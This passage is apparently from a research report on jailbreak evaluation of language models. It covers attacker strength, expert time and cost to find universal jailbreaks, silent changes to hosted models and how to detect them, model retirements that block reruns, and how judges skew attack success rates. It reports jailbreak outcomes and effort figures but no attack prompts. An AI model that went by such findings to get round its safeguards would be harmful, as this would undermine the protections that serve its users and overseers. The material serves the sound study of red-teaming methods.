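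Reassuring results can also decay as attackers improve. If the target stays at 60% and the attacker improves to 80%, the predicted attack success rate rises from 31% to 71%. Panfilov and colleagues advise retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

Their results also weaken one of Franco's arguments about Fable 5.1. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness. A newer Qwen model could well have improved more at persuasion than at search. That would raise PAP's success rate in particular, since PAP relies entirely on the attacker's first attempt. The correlations don't prove this, but they make it risky to assume that a better attacker raises every attack's success rate equally.

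The three Llama 2 models and Llama3-8b were exceptions to the curve. They were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, but later Llama models returned to the general trend. The formula also doesn't account for filters or for how much work a company put into safety, and an attacker trained for jailbreaking could do better than its exam score predicts.

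### How long human experts need

Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will lose their advantage as models overtake them in general ability. So far, experts can still jailbreak models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. These work across a range of harmful requests, so attackers don't need a new one for each.

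Some systems now take more effort to jailbreak. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes using a public technique. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well, so comparing only success rates would have missed the roughly fortyfold difference in effort.

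That comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break.

AISI's more recent result on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 doesn't clearly extend the upward trend. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* in July that AISI's testers had developed universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, often within hours. That time can't be ranked above or below the seven hours for biology requests, because the requests were different and OpenAI had given the testers privileged access that probably sped up the work. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing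 to find similar ones.

AISI attributes the improvement mainly to companies' work on their defenses, and much less to models becoming more capable. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a science exam, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues found that the target's exam score explained 83%, after they excluded the four Llama exceptions.

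The type of attacker may explain much of this disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues used a fixed set of attacker models, and many of the target models outscored every attacker. The competition attacks came from people, who can learn a target's weaknesses and invent new methods. The capability gap therefore gives good reason to expect a frozen attacker model to succeed less often as targets improve, but it is a poor way to predict when human experts will stop succeeding.

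### Effort as a measure

If experts eventually break every system, the success rate of attacks with no limit on effort will always approach 100%, while old static attacks score near zero on the models Franco tested. Neither rate can distinguish a strong defense from a weak one. The time or money an attacker needs still can, and it is closer to what companies are trying to change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and states that the goal is to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

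FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test in the same month that OpenAI published AISI's finding of jailbreaks developed within hours. OpenAI may have made its fixes between the two tests, and AISI's experts had better access. FAR.AI's result shows only that one team, with its own methods and budget, didn't break the model. The main objection to effort as a measure is that it depends on the attacker as much as on the target.

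Different kinds of effort are also hard to compare. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialized chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, while AISI's experts often needed only hours to develop theirs. Dollar costs change with the price of running models, even if the attack and the target stay the same.

Davies calls AISI's time figures "a pretty rough metric" and notes that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders make progress. A team that needed seven hours to jailbreak a model last year may need less time for the same model now because it has learned more. Effort is useful for comparing two systems that the same team attacks at about the same time, with the same tools and access. Over longer periods, effort figures can become as outdated as success rates, and publishing an attack can greatly reduce the time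 needed to repeat it. AISI's expert broke the first of its two models in 10 minutes because someone else had already published the technique, and the seven-hour jailbreak would be just as quick to reuse if its details came out before the company fixed it.

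## Unannounced changes behind the same model name

Researchers can compare two versions of a model only if they know which version they are attacking. With a hosted model they often can't be sure, because the provider can change the model without changing its name.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts that one model name can cover: the weights, system prompts, document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software (the programs that run the model). Providers update these parts on separate schedules. They can also serve different set-ups to different users or regions at the same time, for example during a gradual rollout, so two groups that test "the same model" on the same day may be testing different systems.

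In April 2025, OpenAI released a training update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then rolled it back within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Results from tests of the updated model describe a version that was available for only a few days.

### What a dated snapshot name fixes

| What can change | Does a dated name fix it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot behind an alias | yes | the dated name bypasses the alias |
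| Weights | usually | the provider promises it, but outsiders can't check |
| Numerical precision | not for open-weight models | each host chooses its own |
| Serving software and hardware | no | providers replace them as routine maintenance |
| Provider's own system prompt | no | it is separate from the weights |
| Input and output filters | no | they are separate programs |

A host can serve different weights under the same name, even a versioned one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a researcher who didn't read it could have kept using the old name without realizing the model had changed.

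Hosts often save memory by storing each model weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small open-weight models in up to nine formats each, for a total of 51 combinations. In nine of the 51, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A host that checked only quality could easily have approved these versions.

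The number of bits alone doesn't predict how much the refusal rate changes. One four-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed it by less than 3 points on every model, according to a language-model judge. Two other four-bit formats had larger effects: AWQ changed it by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier audits disagree even on the direction of the effect, which varies with the model and the method. Kadadekar's largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the biggest drops may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell access to.

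Bugs in the systems that serve a model can also change how a target model behaves. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

System prompts have also changed without warning. In 2025, Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a faulty update for the third. Researchers who use a programming interface normally write their own system prompt, but the provider may add a default one. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists default system prompts among the undocumented settings that even honest providers change, along with temperature scaling and penalties for repeated words.

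Changes to filters are hard to separate from changes to the model, since both can cause refusals. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The requests were harmless and contained no jailbreak, so the results show that refusals can change while the model name stays the same, but not how the changes affected attacks.

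OpenAI has offered researchers one clue about its set-up, a code called system_fingerprint that comes with some responses. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, account and settings throughout. Even dated model names returned many different codes. The lowest count among the six was 37, for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, while gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, so a new code suggests that something in the set-up differs, but not necessarily the answers. The company has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface.

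### Tracking a model's probabilities

A more direct approach is to watch the model's output for changes. Before a language model picks a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some endpoints return the highest of these as logarithms, called log-probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to monitor commercial endpoints as follows:

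1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat every hour. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the provider processes requests in batches with other users' requests and may run them on different chips.
4. Average each token's log-probability over 24 requests, then over the next 24. If a response leaves a token out, use the lowest value in that response.
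5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average those differences over all the tokens.

In symbols, with *n* tokens and averages *a* and *b* for the two windows:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

The team flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 is a large shift, about what a token contributes when its probability falls from 60% to 22%.

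The researchers used a high threshold for reporting a change in the field study because they had no record of real changes to check their results against. In laboratory tests, where they knew which models they had altered, they used a more sensitive statistical test and could detect a single step of fine-tuning (a training update on one conversation). The field study therefore probably missed many small changes.

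The study covered 189 endpoints from 10 providers, with hourly requests over more than four months. The team found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample, so this table gives a fairer comparison by using rates calculated from the published counts.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
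|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven providers of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| xAI and Microsoft's Azure | 18 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

The tracking detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints over a combined 6.9 years. That is reassuring, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year. One of the endpoints, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had no detected changes from June to December 2025, yet Ristea and Mavroudis got 129 different codes from the same model name the following spring. The periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that many of the differences behind those codes have little effect on output.

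The suspected changes at open-weight hosts matter for jailbreak research because a paper may name a public model without saying who served it. A reader could download the right weights and still fail to recreate the system the paper tested. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

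Log-probability tracking can miss changes that matter to jailbreak research. A company could replace its filter for weapons requests without affecting the measurements, because the letter "x" gives a filter no reason to act. The method also needs endpoints that return log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, did so. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check there more expensive.

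### Methods that need only text

When an endpoint returns only text, researchers can check for model changes using prompts for which the two most probable next tokens are nearly tied. At temperature zero, a model should always pick its most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny variations in the computation can change which one it picks. A small change to the model can then make it pick the same token every time. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs in their 2026 paper.

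The team sent many one-token prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They sampled each of these 50 times as a reference, then sent five of them three times a day and compared the answers with the reference. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is well above the 0.86 found with log-probabilities, although the endpoints and thresholds were different. One of the eight changes was Together AI's Mistral redirect, which confirms that the method can catch a real replacement.

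Border inputs are harder to use on some newer models. The method works best at temperature zero, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer. It also depends on seeing the first word the model generates, and two of the 131 endpoints the team searched for border inputs hid that word in the model's private reasoning.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the same prompts for every model. It samples several short answers to each prompt, turns them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far these have moved since the first check. Each check takes 800 requests. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model, new serving software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it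 flagged an endpoint run by the host Parasail, and the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers.

For open-weight models, researchers can compare an endpoint's answers with those from a copy of the published weights. This can reveal that the endpoint served the wrong model from the start, which monitoring over time can't. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models this way and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from that of Meta's weights. With about ten samples per prompt, their test had a median 77% chance of catching the distortions they tried.

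In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compared simple features of generated text, such as its length, emotional tone and predictability to another model. They also mixed in text from a second model to imitate a change partway through data collection. With 22,000 texts per sample, the predictability test detected a rise of four or five percentage points in the second model's share, but not a rise of one point. A provider that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model would be hard to catch this way. *API-TAIL* addresses that case by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give.

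The first three sensitivity scores below give the chance that a method ranks an altered model above an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The dollar costs cover hourly checks of one endpoint for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | text, ideally at temperature zero | $2.20 | 0.90 |
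| Model Equality Testing, at temperature zero | text | $67 | 0.88 |
| Behavioral fingerprints | text | 800 short requests per check | caught 8-bit weights at the next check |
| Text features | text | 22,000 texts per sample | caught a 4-point mix, missed a 1-point mix |

Log-probability tracking was scored on fewer models than the other two methods, so the 0.02 gap between its score and that of border inputs means little. The difference in cost is much clearer. Log-probability tracking is the obvious choice where an endpoint supports it, and border inputs are cheap enough for a research group to run throughout an experiment.

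All these methods rely on the provider not trying to hide a change. A provider that recognized the test prompts could keep its answers to them the same while changing everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger check, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. This requires the provider's cooperation, and the infrastructure to do it at commercial scale doesn't exist yet.

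### Weekly tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Researchers can also rerun an ordinary benchmark on a schedule. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Liu and colleagues compared model versions and found no steady improvement against jailbreaks. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024 on five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, using both normal and deliberately altered wording. GPT-3.5's results shifted abruptly between February 12 and 19. Its accuracy with normal wording fell on three tasks, rose on one and stayed about the same on the other. GPT-4's results barely changed.

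The team traced the shift to OpenAI's switch of the gpt-3.5-turbo alias on February 16, 2024. The paper's account of the weekly tests gives the year as 2023, which must be a misprint, because the tests began in 2024 and a footnote dates the switch to 2024.

The team left jailbreaks out of the weekly tests because it didn't have time to run every attack each week. Some smaller fluctuations continued after the switch. Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have kept making minor updates, but ordinary randomness in the model's answers could also explain the fluctuations.

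### When a detected change affects jailbreaks

A detector shows that a model's output has changed, but the change may have nothing to do with safety. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log-probability study probably affected only how the host turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. A switch to lower precision would probably set off a detector regardless of its effect on refusals, which ranged from almost nothing to a near collapse in Kadadekar's tests.

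No published study seems to have measured jailbreak success before and after a change flagged by a detector. The closest comparison is the alias switch of February 2024, which showed up in both these weekly tests and *JailbreakRadar*'s jailbreak results. But that switch was to an entirely new snapshot, so it is weak evidence about the effects of smaller changes to precision or serving software.

Some indirect evidence comes from a study of unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models and found that 187 research papers had used them. They compared three of the services with the official endpoints. In an identification test, 11 of the 24 endpoints they checked appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised.

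Zhang and colleagues then ran four jailbreak attacks and had a language model score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. Under one attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67, even though the identification test had matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At one reseller, the model sold as DeepSeek-Chat looked more like Gemma 2, a small Google model, but the resellers' harmfulness scores differed less from the official ones for DeepSeek-Chat than for Gemini. The identification test therefore didn't reliably show whether a reseller's jailbreak results would be close to the official model's.

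Model Equality Testing detected a difference on all three resellers' Gemini endpoints, which suggests that comparing answers directly is a better way to detect changes than identifying the model. The cause of the gap is unknown. The study compared different endpoints rather than one endpoint before and after an update, and average harmfulness scores aren't the same as attack success rates.

To test the link directly, a group would have to continuously run a detector that needs few requests, and repeat a fixed set of attacks whenever the detector raised an alarm. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attacks' success rate from 40% to 30%, the group would need about 360 requests before the change and another 360 after it, if it treated them as independent samples. It would have to collect the first set before knowing that a change was coming. It would also have to repeat the attacks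 occasionally without an alarm, to catch changes to filters that the detector can't pick up.

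## Retired models and experiments that cannot be rerun

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its family of models for writing code, in three days, leaving researchers only that long to rerun experiments that used it. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts.

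After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited time, without saying how long. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, includes the Codex model code-davinci-002 a second time, with a shutdown date of January 4, 2024, so some access probably lasted until then.

### From release to shutdown

OpenAI now lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model remains available through the company's standard programming interface (API) until its shutdown date.

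OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

Researchers can lose access to a model before its shutdown date. On June 17, 2024, OpenAI closed the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo to new users, three months before shutting it down. After that, a group that had never used the snapshot could not reproduce results on it, though existing users still could.

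After OpenAI shuts down a model, researchers have only the answers they saved. They also lose any versions they fine-tuned, because OpenAI shuts those down with the base model. A group that had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write attack prompts would lose its attacker as well as its target. OpenAI sometimes provides dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but customers have to arrange it with the sales team, which probably rules out most academic groups.

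Different services can also retire the same model on different dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with no change to the API at that time. Microsoft also offers GPT-4o through its Azure cloud service. According to an answer on Microsoft's help site, Microsoft Learn, Azure's standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots ended on March 31, 2026, and its other deployments on October 1. If a paper doesn't report how GPT-4o was accessed, readers can't tell which of these dates applies.

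Notice periods also vary by company. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and gave 60 to 114 days for the Claude models it retired from October 2025 to June 2026. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date when it releases a model and sets the exact date later.

Kim also matched code changes in open-source applications to the official retirement dates to see how developers respond. An estimated 82% of the switches away from retired models came after the shutdown, and for Anthropic's models the figure was 89%. For OpenAI's Assistants API it was only about 13%. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring that service, but developers may also have planned ahead because replacing it took more rewriting. Researchers who have already published a paper probably have even less reason to watch for retirement notices than developers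 whose software is still in use.

In about 8% of the switches that Kim's coders confirmed as genuine, the application had hidden the failure, for example by turning the error into an apologetic chat message. If a jailbreak harness did the same after its target model was retired, a judge would probably score the apology as a refusal, and the attack's success rate would appear to have dropped to 0%.

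### The current schedule

Many of the best-known jailbreak results come from OpenAI models that have reached their shutdown dates or soon will.

| Model | Date announced | Shutdown date | Days of notice | Jailbreak research that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | Nov 6, 2023 | Sept 13, 2024 | 312 | Chen and colleagues; *AmpleGCG*; *JailbreakRadar* |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Sept 26, 2025 | Mar 26, 2026 | 181 | Chen and colleagues |
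| GPT-4, January 2024 | Sept 26, 2025 | Mar 26, 2026 | 181 | Chao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Apr 22, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 92 | He and Li |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | Sept 26, 2025 | Sept 28, 2026 | 367 | Chao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | *AmpleGCG*; *JailbreakRadar* |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | Chen and colleagues |
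| GPT-4o (August and November 2024), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 | He and Li; Huang and colleagues |

OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes those scheduled for September and October 2026, so they appear to have gone ahead. If so, nobody can fully rerun any of the six comparisons that showed how much of an attack's success rate remained on a later target, from AIM on GPT-4 to JARC on GPT-5.6 Sol, because each involves at least one model that OpenAI's standard API no longer serves.

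OpenAI said the April 2026 retirements were meant to improve reliability and simplify model selection, according to an email a user posted in the developer-forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Users replied that the list was unclear. It named the alias gpt-4-turbo without saying whether the snapshot behind it would also be retired. It also gave an October shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview, which one user said had already stopped working in March. OpenAI later named the gpt-4-turbo snapshot explicitly, but still listed gpt-4-1106-preview under both dates. If the user's report was right, a researcher relying on the October date would have planned a rerun on a model that was no longer available.

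OpenAI dates its notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 October 14, 2026, which leaves three months before the shutdown instead of the promised six. OpenAI gives no reason on the page with the notice and didn't mention the notice in its changelog between October 14 and November 5. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but OpenAI hasn't said that either applies. These models also don't resemble the specialized variants that OpenAI lists as examples of its three-month rule.

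### How much research depends on retired models

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. They used a language model to extract the model names from each paper, then matched closed models to their official retirement dates. Of the papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

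As of June 24, 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers had used at least one version that had been deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that had been shut down. In 1,348 papers, or 6.6%, every closed model from the three companies had been shut down. The 71.6% figure is the least serious because it includes models that researchers could still run on that date.

The gap between 71.6% and 34.3% is closing quickly. Every text model that OpenAI had deprecated by that June was due to shut down by December 11, 2026, and 95% of the papers that used closed models used OpenAI's. By mid-December, most of the papers in the 71.6% will probably have used at least one model that has been shut down.

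Dong and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, partly because they couldn't match 28% of the closed-model mentions to a dated release. However, only 14% of the mentions named an exact snapshot, so they often had to assign a date from a family name such as "GPT-4". This could make the counts too high if a paper used a snapshot that stayed available after that date.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) did a similar count for medicine and biology in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell within two years of publication or had already passed. This figure includes retirements that companies had announced but not yet carried out.

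In 256 cases, the company had retired the model before the paper came out. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accounted for 57 of these cases, a third of the papers that used it. Peer review and publication can take up much of the time a commercial model is available, so a group may finish its experiments on a model that is retired before the results are published.

The 41.6% is out of date because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, and both are now due to shut down in January 2027. If every mention of those two models met the two-year test, the share would rise to about 58%. The true figure is probably closer to 58% than to 42%, since most of the mentions in the study date from 2025 or later.

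Wolfrath and colleagues used an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on Azure to extract the model names. If the dates on Microsoft Learn are right, Azure has already retired that snapshot, so nobody can repeat this step there with the same model.

### Retired models and missing code

Counts of retired models don't show how many experiments could be reproduced if the models were still available. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to rerun studies from two major software-engineering conferences in 2024.

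| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Seemed to provide complete, working code and data | 18 |
| Could actually be run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Other papers sometimes overstate this result. Dong and colleagues write that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. But 16 of the 85 didn't use OpenAI models, and Angermeir and colleagues could test only five.

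Missing code and data stopped far more reruns than retired models did. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to repair. Retired models caused problems in five of the 18 more promising studies according to the paper's table, although the count in its text is "at least four". Two of those five still ran in part with other models. The other three never ran, and each had a further problem, such as broken code or an outside service that had closed.

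Model retirement is harder to work around than most of these problems. Angermeir and colleagues could sometimes find an older software library or rewrite a missing script, but they couldn't restore a model that OpenAI had shut down. One study used code-davinci-002, the Codex model, for most of its experiments, so Angermeir and colleagues could repeat only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The failure of all five reruns is also weaker evidence against the original results than it may seem. In four of them, Angermeir and colleagues had to choose the model snapshot themselves, usually because the original paper hadn't named one. In one study, GPT-4's reported success rate at translating Python programs into other languages was 79.9%. When the team reran the experiment with GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, their 95% interval was 46% to 55%. The original researchers may have used a different snapshot,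 or their figure may have been too high, but the rerun can't distinguish between these explanations.

These four were not strictly matched-setting reproductions, because nobody knows whether the model was the same. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots the team chose were due to shut down on October 23, 2026, so the reruns can't be repeated through OpenAI's standard API either.

### A jailbreak target that was gone before publication

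All three studies cover fields much wider than jailbreak research, and none gives a separate figure for jailbreak papers, though the ACL Anthology contains some, including *JailbreakRadar*. The shutdown dates apply to jailbreak research too, since a model disappears for everyone who uses the same service, but the percentages may not. Many jailbreak papers test open-weight models alongside hosted ones, so part of their results may remain reproducible after a shutdown. But testing a claim about how easily GPT-4 can be jailbroken requires GPT-4, while a biomedical group that used GPT-4 to sort records may be able to use another model instead.

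Jailbreak results can quickly become impossible to rerun. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was one of the three main commercial targets in He and Li's attack paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| May 2026 | He and Li run their main tests |
| July 9, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 23, 2026 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
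| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for GPT-4, one of the judges |
| November 2026 | He and Li post the paper |
| January 14, 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, the helper model in the strongest variant |

The target model was already deprecated when He and Li tested it, and it had been retired for more than three months when their paper appeared. Readers could therefore never rerun that part of the work through OpenAI's standard API. He and Li released their code, so the obstacle here is the model's retirement.

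OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that He and Li used for their follow-up. Their strongest variant succeeded about half as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as it had on the retired model. If they hadn't published both figures, a reader who followed OpenAI's advice and got the lower one might have concluded that the original was exaggerated. The two models could be tested side by side only during the two weeks in July when both were available.

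The paper's tests on open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 will remain the easiest to rerun. Even there, the strongest variant needs GPT-4o as its helper, so researchers must reproduce it before the January shutdown if they want to match the original settings. The variant that uses only the target model has no such deadline, provided that researchers score the answers with the two downloadable judges that He and Li used.

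## Changing the judge that scores the answers

Huang and colleagues compared seven jailbreak papers and found seven ways of deciding whether an attack had worked. Some papers checked whether the model had refused, some whether the answer was harmful, and others whether it broke OpenAI's or Meta's safety policy. Because these are different tests, two judges can disagree about an answer without either being wrong.

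### Four kinds of judge

The cheapest judge to run is a phrase rule like the one in the invented experiment, which passes any answer without a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". It always gives the same answer the same verdict, but it passes nonsense as well as real help. It can also miss successes, because some answers apologize and then help. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of the persuasion attack PAP in which the measured success rate was zero on every model under a phrase rule, but up to 43% on GPT models under another judge.

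A trained classifier is a model that researchers have fine-tuned on labeled answers to give a verdict. It is least reliable on answers that don't resemble its training examples. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one that passed answers containing only the markers a model uses for an unknown word or the end of a text.

Many groups instead prompt a general language model with written instructions and ask for a yes or no. The wording of those instructions can greatly change the score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers to 400 HarmBench requests using 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the sensitivity to wording probably came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set.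 The share of answers judged harmful varied by up to 39.6 percentage points for these requests and by at most 5.4 points for any other topic.

A graded rubric asks the language model for several scores and combines them by formula. The best-known example, StrongREJECT, asks whether the model refused (*r* = 1 if it did, 0 if not), and how specific (*s*) and convincing (*c*) the answer was, each from 1 to 5:

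score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

A refusal scores 0, and an answer with top marks scores 1. If any score above 0.5 counts as a success, an answer rated 3 on both scales just fails, while one rated 3 and 4 passes. A rubric is better than a phrase rule at catching empty answers, but it can reject partly helpful ones, and the language model applying it may rate a wrong answer as specific and convincing.

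### How judge errors change the success rate

Two error figures are enough to predict what a judge does to a success rate. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it passes by mistake. If the true ASR is the share of answers that really succeeded, the judge passes recall × true ASR of all answers correctly. The remaining answers, 1 − true ASR, are failures, and it wrongly passes a fraction of them equal to the false-positive rate. Adding the two gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

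observed ASR = recall × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

For a judge with a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, this gives:

| True ASR | Real successes passed | Failures passed by mistake | Observed ASR | Share of passed answers that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.8% | 6.0% | 44.8% | 87% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 9.0% | 18.7% | 52% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 17% |
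| 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row, but its errors distort the observed rate far more in the lower rows. At a true rate of 40%, the observed rate is about a tenth higher than the true rate. At 2%, it is almost six times the true rate, because nearly all the answers are failed attacks and the judge counts some of them as successes. If a company cuts the true rate twentyfold, from 40% to 2%, the observed rate falls less than fourfold. Further improvement cannot bring the observed rate below 10%.

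Small disagreements between judges also matter more as models get safer. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) used two judges to score one defended model's answers to three attacks. GPT-4o mini rated 0%, 0% and 2% of the answers harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 4%, 5% and 7% harmful. The judges agreed on at least 92% of the answers, but the rates are so low that switching from GPT-4o mini to Claude more than triples the result for the third attack. The same level of agreement would be reassuring if the success rate were around 40%.

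### Tests against human labels

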